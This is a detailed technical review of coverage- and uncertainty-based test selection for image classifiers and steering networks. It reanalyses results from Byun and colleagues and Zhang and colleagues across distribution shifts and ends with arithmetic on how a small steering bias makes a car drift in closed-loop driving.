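The team trained nine models, using three network designs on each of three tasks. The tasks were steering from images of 96 × 96 pixels, classifying handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and classifying small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). In the steering versions, LeNet (a small convolutional network) had 54,000 weights, Network-in-Network had 965,000, and ResNet-32 (a much deeper design) had 470,000.

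| Task | Training images | Master suite | Contents of the master suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 90,500 | Images from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, and corrupted digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 88,000 | Newly collected photographs and corrupted ones |
| Steering | 27,046 | 55,262 | Separately collected Udacity recordings |

The available test sets for digits and CIFAR-10 held more than a million images. The team used random samples, largely because recording which neuron targets each test reached took so much memory.

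Byun and colleagues do not name the roads in the steering pool or say how many drives it includes. Its 55,262 images may come from Udacity's El Camino Real recordings, but no evidence confirms this.

ResNet-32's mean absolute error on the new drives was about eight times its error on the training data (0.0959 against 0.0117). LeNet's error doubled, from 0.0304 to 0.0610, and Network-in-Network's fell, from 0.0603 to 0.0504.

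The team's validation frames probably came from the same recordings as its training data. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) gives the size of Udacity's training set as 33,808 images, and the team trained on 27,046, or 80 per cent of that, which suggests that it kept the other 20 per cent for validation. If the team picked those frames at random, most had a near-duplicate in the training data. That would help to explain why ResNet-32's validation error, 0.0102, was lower than its training error.

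### Building and scoring the suites

The team built each suite with the greedy selection described earlier, using the same random order for every criterion and stopping at 10,000 tests, or sooner if no remaining test in the pool would raise coverage. The cap matters because larger suites find more failures whatever the criterion. Without a cap, a criterion so fine that it accepted every test would find every failure in the pool but would be useless for choosing tests. The baseline was a random suite of 10,000 tests.

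The team then sorted the pool by the model's uncertainty and repeated the selection. They measured uncertainty by entropy for the classifiers and by dropout variance for the steering models. For a second baseline, prioritisation alone, they took the 10,000 most uncertain tests without using a coverage criterion.

Most criteria have a setting, such as the number of bins or sections, so the team ran several versions of each. They gave each suite one score for failures and another for semantic balance. In a separate experiment, they added the selected tests to the training data and measured how much this helped.

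### The reversal in the failure scores

The table shows the failure scores for the main criteria in random order, with prioritisation alone in the last column. Higher scores are better. The surprise column uses the coarser of two settings, and multisection coverage uses 10 sections per neuron.

| Model | Random | Manifold, 5 bins | Manifold, 6 bins | Surprise | Boundary | Multisection | Prioritisation alone |
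|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.410 |
| Digits, Network-in-Network | 0.115 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.244 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.310 |
| Digits, ResNet-32 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.409 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.245 |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 0.011 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.155 | 0.039 | 0.093 | 0.372 |
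| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.178 | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.433 |
| Steering, LeNet | 0.160 | 0.345 | 0.467 | – | 0.204 | 0.199 | 0.656 |
| Steering, Network-in-Network | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.650 | – | 0.354 | 0.296 | 0.783 |
| Steering, ResNet-32 | 0.171 | 0.309 | 0.400 | – | 0.155 | 0.350 | 0.557 |

The random score of 0.011 for one CIFAR-10 model is almost certainly a misprint for about 0.11, since the other two are 0.114 and 0.112.

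Manifold coverage scored about a third lower than random choice on digits, but on steering it scored well above random choice and was the best coverage criterion for all three networks. The top of the ranking changed partly because distance-based surprise, which led on digits and on two of the three CIFAR-10 models, needs classes and so could not be used on steering. Its absence does not explain why manifold coverage improved so much relative to random choice.

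The neuron-based criteria never scored above random choice on the two classification tasks. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that several recent studies had also questioned whether such criteria are useful for guiding tests.

Prioritisation alone scored highest for every model. Combining it with a coverage criterion lowered the score in every case, because the criterion skips uncertain tests that reach no new target. With the pool sorted by uncertainty, manifold coverage also lost most of its lead on steering. Multisection coverage with 20 sections scored 0.599 for LeNet and 0.709 for Network-in-Network, ahead of manifold coverage with six bins at 0.517 and 0.686. Manifold coverage stayed ahead only for ResNet-32, by 0.410 to 0.388.

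### When a steering error counts as a failure

A steering error counts as a failure only above a threshold, and the 2021 paper does not include one. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, repeats the experiment and supplies the rule. With f(x) for the model's output and y for the recorded label, a test is a failure when

$$|f(x)-y|>\delta$$

The thesis gives no value of δ for the steering models. In an earlier experiment, on networks that guide an aircraft along a taxiway, Byun used a threshold of 0.25 with outputs between −1 and 1. Nothing indicates that the steering experiment used the same value or scale.

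The missing value of δ affects which frames count as failures as well as how many. With a small δ, a slight wobble on a straight road is a failure, so straight frames could make up most of the failures. With a large δ, nearly all failures come from sharp bends, and any rule that selects more bends will look good. The criteria could rank differently in the two cases, and the published results are not enough to tell whether they do.

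### What the scores measure

Byun and colleagues define the failure score as the share of tests in a suite on which the model fails. The published numbers do not fit this definition. A model should fail about as often on a random suite as on the whole pool. But the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet was wrong on 31 per cent of test images, and its random suite scored 0.114. ResNet-32 was wrong on only 14 per cent, and its random suite scored 0.112.

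The plots of failure counts conflict with the definition too. The best steering suite for LeNet without prioritisation scored 0.467, which would mean 4,670 failures in 10,000 tests, but the plot's vertical axis ends at 1,000.

The numbers do fit the share of all failures in the pool that a suite contains. A random suite of 10,000 tests from a pool of N should contain about 10,000/N of the pool's failures, however accurate the model is:

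| Task | 10,000/N | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.110 | 0.110 to 0.115 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.114 | 0.112 and 0.114, leaving out the misprint |
| Steering | 0.181 | 0.160 to 0.174 |

The steering plots support this reading. If a score is a share of the pool's failures, then dividing the number of failures found by the score gives the total. The highest mark on each plot's axis is a rough guide to the number that the best suite found:

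| Steering network | Random order: top mark ÷ best score | Sorted by uncertainty: top mark ÷ best score |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1,000 ÷ 0.467 = 2,100 | 1,400 ÷ 0.656 = 2,100 |
| Network-in-Network | 1,400 ÷ 0.650 = 2,200 | 1,800 ÷ 0.783 = 2,300 |
| ResNet-32 | 1,000 ÷ 0.400 = 2,500 | 1,400 ÷ 0.557 = 2,500 |

The two estimates agree for each network and put the failure rate of the steering pool at only 4 to 5 per cent. For LeNet, a random suite would contain about 340 failures, the better manifold suite about 1,000 and the prioritised suite about 1,400. A person who checked the 10,000 prioritised frames would find failures in about 14 per cent of them, not the 66 per cent they would expect if they read the score of 0.656 as a failure rate.

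On this reading, scores from different tasks are not comparable. The CIFAR-10 version of LeNet failed on about 27,400 images in its pool, so even a perfect suite of 10,000 images could score only 0.365. Prioritisation scored 0.245, or 67 per cent of that maximum. On steering, a perfect suite could score 1, and prioritisation scored 0.656 for LeNet, or 66 per cent of the maximum. Relative to the maximum, it worked about equally well on both tasks.

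### Suites that stopped early

Both readings of the score rank suites of equal size the same way. On the second reading, a suite that stops early is at a disadvantage because a small suite cannot contain many of the pool's failures, and this can make its score misleading. On digits, for example, neuron coverage at its lowest threshold scored only 0.001 for LeNet, against 0.110 for random choice. If its suite ran out of targets after 50 tests, it had a 200th of the random suite's tests and about a 110th of its failures, so its tests failed nearly twice as often. Byun and colleagues observe that neuron coverage found failures very efficiently at first and then ran out of targets.

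The published scores don't include the size of each suite, so the failure rate per test is unknown for the criteria that stopped early. On digits, though, manifold coverage gave nearly the same result with five bins as with six. Six bins make many more cells, so if the five-bin version had run out of cells early, the six-bin version should have selected more tests and found more failures. Both suites therefore probably reached 10,000 tests, which would mean that manifold coverage chose worse tests than random selection did.

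On steering, the six-bin version found about a third more failures than the five-bin one for every network. The five-bin suite probably ran out of cells, and the authors describe its curve as levelling off. If so, its failure rate per test is even further above that of random choice than its score suggests. The reversal between digits and steering holds either way.

### The mix of steering angles

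The balance scores compare each suite's mix of steering angles with the training data, where 1 means identical. The random suites reflect the master suite itself, whose mix was far from the training mix:

| Suite | LeNet | Network-in-Network | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.641 |
| Manifold, 5 bins | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Manifold, 6 bins | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.766 |
| Boundary | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.699 |
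| Prioritisation alone | 0.643 | 0.868 | 0.689 |

Manifold coverage raised the balance to about 0.8. Each bin holds an equal share of the training images, so a suite spread evenly over the bins tends to resemble the training data. On digits and CIFAR-10, the pools already had equal numbers of each class and random suites scored 0.976 to 0.990, so manifold coverage could not add much. For three of the six models, the five-bin version scored about 0.03 lower than random choice.

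Byun and colleagues conclude that manifold coverage is the best way to get a balanced suite, and write that prioritisation lowered balance in every case. But in their steering results, prioritisation alone raised balance for all three networks, and its score of 0.868 for Network-in-Network was the highest balance of any steering suite.

High balance is also a doubtful goal here. The team assumes the training data approximates the conditions the model will meet, but it chose the steering pool to represent a different environment. A suite that restores the training mix therefore removes part of the shift the pool was meant to provide.

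### More failures did not mean better retraining

To test the suites as training data, the team set aside two thirds of each master suite for testing and selected 1,000 tests from the remaining third. It added them to the original training data and trained for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data. The resulting mean absolute errors on steering were:

| Suite added to the training data | LeNet | Network-in-Network | ResNet-32 |
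|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.088 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| Manifold, 6 bins | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Multisection, 20 sections | 0.068 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Prioritisation alone | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.050 |

Multisection coverage did at least as well as manifold coverage for every network, although it had found far fewer failures. Prioritisation had found the most failures, but it did worse than random choice for LeNet and Network-in-Network. The authors suspect that many failures have the same underlying cause, so adding them all teaches the model little. This is plausible for video, where the 1,000 most uncertain frames may come from a few bends in the road.

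LeNet's error on the full pool was 0.0610 before retraining, so every suite in the table seems to have made it worse, which is strange. The results for the other two networks may be too good. If the team divided the pool by frame, the retraining data included near-duplicates of many test frames, as happens with any random split of one recording.

### Does novelty explain the reversal?

Byun and colleagues attribute the steering results to the master suite, which came from a different environment than the training data. They argue that criteria that reward novelty beyond the training data do well in that situation. These criteria include both versions of manifold coverage, boundary coverage, and neuron coverage with a high threshold.

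The argument is plausible for boundary coverage, which counts only activations outside the training range. On digits, it scored between an eighth and a half as much as random choice. On steering, it beat random choice for LeNet and scored twice as high for Network-in-Network. But for ResNet-32 it scored 0.155, slightly below random choice. Multisection coverage, which rewards variety inside the training range, scored 0.350. The authors suspect that ResNet-32's batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, helped multisection coverage. Neuron coverage with the high threshold scored 0.044 for ResNet-32, the lowest score in that row. Early stopping may account for some of this, but the scores alone give the novelty explanation mixed support.

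The other two pools were also shifted. The digit pool contained images from another dataset and corrupted digits, and accuracy there was 7 to 9 percentage points below validation accuracy. The CIFAR-10 pool contained new photographs and corrupted ones. Comparing steering with these tasks therefore means comparing kinds of shift, and all three pools had plenty of unfamiliar images for a rule that rewards novelty to find.

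If the new environment made manifold coverage effective, one might expect the largest gain for the network that coped worst with it. The opposite happened:

| Steering network | Error on new drives ÷ training error | Manifold (6 bins) ÷ random score | Prioritisation ÷ random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| LeNet | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-32 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

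Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but the last column agrees with an earlier result in the thesis. Byun ranked new digits by entropy for four classifiers and measured how close each ranking came to a perfect one. The score was 94.8 per cent for the classifier that got 96 per cent of the new digits right, and 87.9 per cent for the one that got 73 per cent right. Uncertainty may be a poorer guide to failures in models that perform badly on shifted data.

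### Crowded cells and rare scenes

Manifold coverage could have gained on the steering task even without novel images, because it removes images from crowded cells and keeps rare ones. Whether this helps depends on whether the failures are among the rare images or in the crowded cells.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 images, ten crowded cells hold 90 images each, and the other 100 images each have a cell to themselves. Manifold coverage selects 110 images, ten from the crowded cells and all 100 rare ones.

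| Failure rate in crowded cells | Failure rate among rare images | Failure rate of the pool | Failure rate of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

The same rule is about five times better than random choice in one pool and five times worse in the other, and neither case involves a difference from the training data.

A driving recording probably resembles the upper row. Long stretches of straight road produce thousands of similar frames that a steering model handles well, while the large errors come from rare sharp bends. The balance scores fit this account because they show that manifold coverage changed the mix of steering angles considerably. In the digit pool, the failures may lie among corrupted images that the autoencoder places close together. Both explanations are only possibilities, because the published results do not show which frames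 each suite contained.

Several other things changed between the tasks besides the shift, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the new environment. The steering task used a continuous output instead of classes, a failure threshold instead of wrong answers, dropout variance instead of entropy, and frames probably taken from video instead of separate pictures. All three steering networks also used the same pool, so their results do not independently confirm one another. If a difficult bend lasts five seconds and the camera saves ten frames per second, LeNet's 2,100 failures would come from only 42 bends. The authors caution that the random order and the cap of 10,000 affect the results.

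To isolate the effect of the shift, a tester would keep the steering networks and the failure threshold fixed and change only the pool. One pool would contain new drives from the training environment, and the other would contain drives from a new environment, with the same number of drives and frames and the same mix of steering angles. Repeating the selection in many random orders would show how much the ranking varies by chance. If manifold coverage beat random choice only in the new environment, novelty would be the better explanation, but if it won by the same margin on both pools, the better explanation would be that it removes near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues have since compared selection rules across five kinds of shift, which separates some of the possible causes.

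## Testing whether the kind of shift changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 15 selection methods, including random choice, and 13 models. Some of the models classify handwritten digits, film reviews or Android apps, and the others steer a car. The study has 30 settings, each pairing one model with one pool of tests. In each setting, the team used every applicable method to select 50, 100, 150 and 200 tests. Five methods need class probabilities, so they work only in the 22 settings with a classifier. This gives 1,640 combinations of method, number of tests and setting (10 × 4 × 30 + 5 × 4 × 22), of which 320 come from the 8 steering settings.

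The ten methods that work for steering include random choice, neuron coverage, multisection coverage and likelihood-based surprise. GD and STD search for a varied set of images. CES is meant to match the distribution of the whole pool, PACE takes representatives from clusters of similar inputs, EST samples adaptively, guided by surprise, and DR balances several goals.

The team judged each suite by how many failures it contained, how well it predicted the model's score on the whole pool, and how much the model improved after retraining on it.

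### Four shifted versions of one driving test

Zhang and colleagues tested four steering models, three versions of DAVE-2 and the larger Epoch (19 million weights), on an unshifted pool of 5,614 Udacity frames. They tested only Epoch on the four shifted pools. Half of each shifted pool is original frames, and the other half is corrupted frames, adversarial frames, a set in which 80 per cent of frames show turns (label shift), or Sully Chen's California recordings (natural shift). They made a third of the adversarial frames with each of three attack methods (FGSM, BIM and PGD).

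The fifth kind of shift in the study, a change over time, applies only to the Android apps.

This mixing may make the rankings look more stable than they are. All five pools contain original frames, so a method that does well on those frames has an advantage in every pool.

### Counting failures without a single threshold

Zhang and colleagues counted mispredictions at eleven thresholds from 0° to 25° and averaged the counts, so that the result would not depend on a single failure threshold. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, they are 2.5° apart. An error of 6° on one frame then exceeds three of them (0°, 2.5° and 5°) and adds 3/11, or about 0.27, to the average. An error above 25° adds 1.

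This avoids the problem with the steering results of Byun and colleagues, whose threshold is unknown. But it hides whether the ranking differs between small and large errors. The 0° threshold adds nothing useful, because the error on practically every frame exceeds it. The four budgets average 125 frames, so this threshold automatically gives each method about 11.4 mispredictions.

The table shows Epoch's mispredictions, averaged over the four budgets:

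| Pool | Random choice | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.32 | 57.66 | 36.02 | 17.16 |
| Corrupted | 31.48 | 69.02 | 49.80 | 43.41 |
| Adversarial | 56.43 | 121.98 | 100.48 | 53.91 |
| Label shift | 47.61 | 61.50 | 42.77 | 43.77 |
| Natural shift | 28.25 | 61.16 | 31.05 | 28.32 |

Neuron coverage ranked first in all five pools. On the original data, it found 2.1 times as many mispredictions as random choice, or 2.9 times as many excluding the automatic 11.4.

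Under label shift, neuron coverage's lead over random choice shrank to a factor of 1.3. Random choice found 48 mispredictions, up from 27, while neuron coverage found 62, up from 58. Neuron coverage may find failures on the original data largely by selecting turns, which random choice also selects when the pool contains plenty of them.

A count of mispredictions can include the same fault many times. To estimate the number of distinct faults, the team grouped mispredicted frames by appearance and counted the groups each suite reached. On original data, suites selected by neuron coverage reached 10.5 groups, against 5.9 for randomly selected suites. Under label shift, they found more mispredictions than the random suites but reached slightly fewer groups, 10.6 against 11.2.

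The team checked that a group represents one fault by retraining a model on 85 per cent of the group's frames. Over three driving groups, accuracy rose by an average of 87 per cent on the remaining frames of the same group and 19 per cent on other groups. The 87 per cent is too high if neighbouring video frames were split between the retraining and test sets. The group counts also contain an error, since DR's entry for the corrupted driving pool is −0.75 groups.

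### Below first place, the order changes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rankings are largely stable across kinds of shift, so a tester need not change method when the shift changes. For Epoch, the same method stays in first place, but the order below it changes considerably.

Likelihood-based surprise found fewer mispredictions than random choice on original data (17.16 against 27.32) but more on corrupted data (43.41 against 31.48). This may be because blur and noise produce unusual activations and also make steering harder, so surprising frames in the corrupted pool tend to be difficult. In the original pool, a frame may be surprising because of an odd building beside an easy stretch of road. Multisection coverage came second on original, corrupted and adversarial data but fell below random choice under label shift.

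Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without DR, the ranking of the other nine methods on Epoch's original data has a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking on adversarial data, 0.68 with natural shift, 0.57 with label shift and 0.50 with corrupted data. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance, because several methods in the middle of the ranking differ by only one or two mispredictions.

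The choice of model changes the winner even without a shift. These are the counts for the four steering models on the same 5,614 original frames:

| Model | Random choice | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, version 1 | 41.75 | 71.95 | 65.59 | 65.20 |
| DAVE-2, version 2 | 38.68 | 56.11 | 38.86 | 71.98 |
| DAVE-2, version 3 | 34.86 | 29.36 | 53.20 | 38.39 |
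| Epoch | 27.32 | 57.66 | 36.02 | 17.16 |

Neuron coverage ranked first for two models, surprise for one and multisection coverage for one. Versions 1 and 2 have the same number of weights (2,116,983), but a different method ranked first for each. For version 3, neuron coverage did worse than random choice. All the shifted driving pools used the Epoch model, so the study cannot show whether neuron coverage would also rank first on shifted data for a model where it did not rank first before the shift.

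### What the steering score measures

Readers need to know what the models' scores mean to judge how hard each shift was. Epoch scores 98.41 per cent on the original frames. Steering has no accuracy in the ordinary sense, so this score must be one minus some average error, most likely the mean squared error (MSE) or its square root (RMSE).

The misprediction counts can settle the question. Random choice gave 27.32 mispredictions in an average of 125 frames, so the average frame exceeded 27.32 × 11/125, or 2.40, of the eleven thresholds. One of these is the threshold of 0°. The other 1.40 imply a mean absolute error of at least 1.40 × 2.5°, or 3.5°, and an RMSE can never be smaller than the mean absolute error. The same calculation gives a minimum for each model, to compare with the RMSE that its score would imply under different readings:

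| Model | Minimum RMSE from the counts | Score is 1 − RMSE, labels in radians | Score is 1 − MSE, labels are degrees ÷ 25 | Score is 1 − MSE, labels in radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, version 1 | 6.7° | 2.1° | 4.8° | 10.9° |
| DAVE-2, version 2 | 6.0° | 2.5° | 5.2° | 11.9° |
| DAVE-2, version 3 | 5.2° | 1.7° | 4.3° | 9.8° |
| Epoch | 3.5° | 0.9° | 3.2° | 7.2° |

Only the last column is above the minimum for every model. So if the thresholds are evenly spaced, the score is one minus the MSE, and the labels are probably in radians. The label of 0.2 that marks a sharp turn in the label-shift pool would then be about 11.5°, not 5°.

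### How hard the shifted frames were

Each shifted pool is half original, so its MSE is the average of the two halves. Rearranging gives the error on the shifted half:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{shifted}} = 2\,\text{MSE}_{\text{pool}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{original}}$$

This assumes that the original half is a fair sample of the original frames. The last column shows the result of the same step for the mispredictions under random choice.

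| Pool | Score | MSE of the pool | MSE of the shifted half | Mispredictions for the shifted half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.41% | 0.0159 | – | 27.3, all original |
| Corrupted | 97.19% | 0.0281 | 0.0403 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial | 56.05% | 0.4395 | 0.8631 | 85.5 |
| Label shift | 95.85% | 0.0415 | 0.0671 | 67.9 |
| Natural shift | 98.44% | 0.0156 | 0.0153 | 29.2 |

On Sully Chen's recordings, Epoch's error was about 0.015, no worse than the 0.016 on original data. The misprediction counts were also similar, at 29.2 and 27.3. Even if the score were one minus the RMSE, the error on Chen's frames would be 0.015. The natural-shift pool changed the road, the car and the camera, but it did not make the task harder for the model. The stable ranking on this pool is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold in a new environment where the model performs poorly.

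The low error does not prove that Epoch steers well in California's coastal towns either, since most of the chosen frames may show nearly straight road.

Apart from the attacks, label shift raised the error most, to an MSE about four times that of the original frames. It kept the same scenery and only made turns more frequent. The corrupted frames also show familiar roads, and adversarial frames are rare in ordinary driving. None of the four pools combines unfamiliar streets with a large rise in error, the case that matters most to someone preparing a car for a new city.

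### The same shift gives opposite results on digits

The adversarial pools show how much a ranking can depend on the task. The table compares Epoch with LeNet-5, a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Pool | Digits: random choice | Digits: neuron coverage | Steering: random choice | Steering: neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 2.00 | 27.32 | 57.66 |
| Corrupted | 14.25 | 6.75 | 31.48 | 69.02 |
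| Adversarial | 61.25 | 1.75 | 56.43 | 121.98 |
| Label shift | 1.75 | 1.00 | 47.61 | 61.50 |
| Natural shift | 9.50 | 13.00 | 28.25 | 61.16 |

Choosing test inputs by neuron coverage revealed 1/35 as many failures as random choice on adversarial digits, but more than twice as many on adversarial driving frames.

The likely reason is that neuron coverage selected almost all its images from the original half of the pool. LeNet-5 classified 98.68 per cent of the original digits correctly and 50.06 per cent of the mixed pool, so it misclassified about 98.6 per cent of the adversarial half. A suite with 1.75 failures in 125 images can therefore have contained only about two adversarial images.

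For steering, neuron coverage did the reverse. A count of 121.98 out of 125 means that at least 73 per cent of the selected frames had errors above 25°, and most of these were probably adversarial. The attack may have raised activations in Epoch, leading neuron coverage to select the altered images, and lowered them in LeNet-5, leading it to pass over them. Whatever the reason, the method's score in a mixed pool depended heavily on which half it drew from.

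Results from text models also cast doubt on neuron coverage as a general method. Choosing adversarial film reviews by neuron coverage revealed no failures, while choosing them at random revealed 39. Zhang and colleagues recommend neuron coverage for models that output a number, such as a steering angle, and distance-based surprise for classifiers. But their only task with a numerical output was steering on Udacity frames, so the evidence does not extend to such models in general.

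### Earlier doubts about neuron coverage

Neuron coverage had a poor reputation by the time of this study. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that a larger test set usually has higher coverage. Researchers had earlier added adversarial images to a test set and treated the resulting rise in coverage as evidence that coverage tracks failures. With 5,000 ordinary photographs, one classifier had a multisection coverage of 58.53 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50 per cent.

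They then held the suite size fixed at 100, 500 or 1,000 images and built 500 suites at each size, with random proportions of ordinary and adversarial images. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur on Udacity frames, coverage by the neuron criteria generally did not rise with the share of failures. Coverage by likelihood-based surprise correlated at least moderately with failures in more than half of the combinations.

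Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed two attack algorithms so that the altered images would also activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight models, two of them versions of DAVE-2. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

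These findings are compatible with Epoch's results. Chen and colleagues compared the coverage of randomly mixed test suites, and Harel-Canada and colleagues generated new images, whereas Zhang and colleagues used coverage to pick frames from a fixed pool. Frames that strongly activate a particular steering network may be hard for it even if a suite's total coverage is only weakly related to the failures the suite exposes. The weak result for the third version of DAVE-2 suggests that this may not hold for an untested network.

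### Suites that find failures misjudge the overall error

Methods that are good at finding failures are bad at estimating a model's overall performance. The table gives averages over the eight steering settings. The estimation error is the gap between performance on the selected suite and on the whole pool.

| Method | Mispredictions | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 66.1 | 20.0% |
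| Multisection coverage | 52.2 | 13.4% |
| CES | 49.8 | 10.0% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 45.3 | 6.9% |
| EST | 38.9 | 2.0% |
| Random choice | 38.3 | 1.6% |

The values in the two columns fall together, as expected when suites are chosen for hard frames. The pattern is even clearer for classifiers. Distance-based surprise found the most failures in 21 of 22 settings, averaging 105 in 125 tests, but its estimation error was 73 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random choice.

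CES was especially disappointing on steering because its designers meant it to estimate performance. EST, which has the same purpose, did nearly as well as random choice on steering but had an error of 22.7 per cent on classifiers. For classifiers, the team guided EST with distance-based surprise or the model's confidence, which probably led it to favour inputs on which the model failed.

The estimation errors for steering are useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on their own. Epoch scores 98.41 per cent on the original data, so a suite can overstate its score by at most 1.59 points. PACE's suites had fewer mispredictions than random ones, yet their estimation error was 4.5 per cent. Either those suites contained a few very large errors or the estimation error is on a different scale from the score.

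### Retraining helped mainly against attacks

Zhang and colleagues retrained the steering models either on the selected frames alone or on those frames plus the original training data. Including the original data gave a larger average improvement, 3.72 points against 1.67, and the researchers recommend it for images.

That average depends on one pool, the adversarial one. With 50 selected frames, retraining on that pool improved Epoch by 26.77 points when the training data was included and by 7.43 when it was not. Over the other seven steering settings and all four budgets, the improvement was larger without the training data, at 0.78 points compared with 0.27. For a change of environment without an attack, the results therefore favour retraining on the selected frames alone, though the gains are small.

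Retraining Epoch on the training data plus the extra frames lowered its score on original data by about 1.5 points at every budget. A few dozen extra frames can hardly change a large training set, so the additional training itself probably caused the drop.

PACE had the highest average improvement on steering, 5.25 points, and STD was almost level at 5.24. Here too, PACE's high average comes mostly from the adversarial pool, where it gained 40.66 points, compared with an average of 0.19 in the other seven settings. CES gained only 13.59 points on adversarial data but averaged 0.33 in the other settings. A tester who expects new streets rather than attacks therefore has little reason to prefer PACE.

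Finding more failures did not make a suite better for retraining, as Byun and colleagues also found. Neuron coverage found about twice as many mispredictions as PACE in the adversarial pool but improved the model less, by 35.82 points. For classifiers, distance-based surprise found by far the most failures, but retraining on them lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average.

A method designed for retraining on shifted data did not perform best either. The method, which Hu, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2022, selects the most uncertain inputs from the familiar part of a pool and random inputs from the unfamiliar part. In the 22 classification settings, the only ones where it can be applied, it improved accuracy by 4.01 points, compared with 4.37 for multisection coverage.

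Rankings for retraining also changed with the budget. Across all settings, STD went from last place to first as the budget grew from 50 to 200, and its average improvement rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points.

### How the results compare with Byun's

Both studies used Udacity frames, but they overlap less than this suggests:

| | Byun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering pool | 55,262 frames, all from separate recordings | 5,614 frames, all original or half shifted |
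| Largest suite | 10,000 frames, 18% of the pool | 200 frames, 3.6% of the pool |
| Failure score | Probably the share of the pool's failures, at one unknown threshold | Mispredictions averaged over eleven thresholds |
| Steering methods found only in this study | Manifold coverage, boundary coverage, dropout variance | Surprise, GD, STD, CES, PACE, EST, DR |

Zhang did not test dropout variance or manifold coverage, the two methods that did best in Byun's steering tests. Both tested neuron coverage, but some of Byun's suites stopped early because the method ran out of new neurons to cover. Zhang's suites must have been close to full size, since one averaged 121.98 mispredictions out of a possible 125. A method that keeps choosing frames after it runs out of new neurons has more chances to find failures.

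Byun and Zhang also selected inputs by surprise differently. Byun spread the selection over the whole range of surprise, while Zhang took the most surprising inputs, which are more likely to be failures. In Byun's classification tests, ranking by uncertainty found more failures than distance-based surprise did. In Zhang's tests, distance-based surprise found 105 failures on average, and the best uncertainty measure found 59.

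Multisection coverage allows the closest comparison between Byun's and Zhang's studies. It beat random choice for all three of Byun's steering networks, and Byun and colleagues attributed their unusual steering results to a pool from a new environment. In Zhang's study, on the original frames with no added shift, it clearly beat random choice for three of the four steering models and roughly tied for the fourth. A neuron-based criterion can therefore look effective on steering without a shifted pool. The other possible explanation for Byun's results, that driving recordings contain many similar frames of straight road, may be enough. Zhang and colleagues did not test manifold coverage, so it remains open whether the same is true of that criterion.

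## Steering error on recorded frames and failures in closed-loop driving

Byun, Zhang and their colleagues counted steering failures only on recorded frames, where a wrong angle doesn't affect the next frame. In closed-loop driving, a wrong angle turns the car, so the camera films the next frame from a slightly different place.

When a steering error moves the car towards the verge, the view is usually less familiar to the model, since recordings of human driving contain few views from there. The model may then make a larger error, which moves the car further from the centre. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the snowball effect.

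### How far a small bias moves the car

Suppose a car drives at speed v on a straight road, has a wheelbase L, and steers by a constant angle δ too far to the left. Its heading changes at a rate of v tan δ / L. After t seconds it points vt tan δ / L radians away from the lane, and for small angles its sideways speed is v times that. Adding up the sideways speed over time gives the drift:

$$y=\frac{v^2t^2\tan\delta}{2L}$$

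Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with an error of 1° at the steering wheel. With a steering ratio of 16, the error at the front wheels, δ, is 0.0625°.

| Time | Distance driven | Heading error | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.35° | 0.05 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 0.69° | 0.18 m |
| 3 s | 45 m | 1.04° | 0.41 m |
| 4 s | 60 m | 1.39° | 0.73 m |
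| 5 s | 75 m | 1.74° | 1.14 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after 4.3 seconds, or after 2.2 seconds at twice the speed. In an offline test, the same model has a mean absolute error of only 1°.

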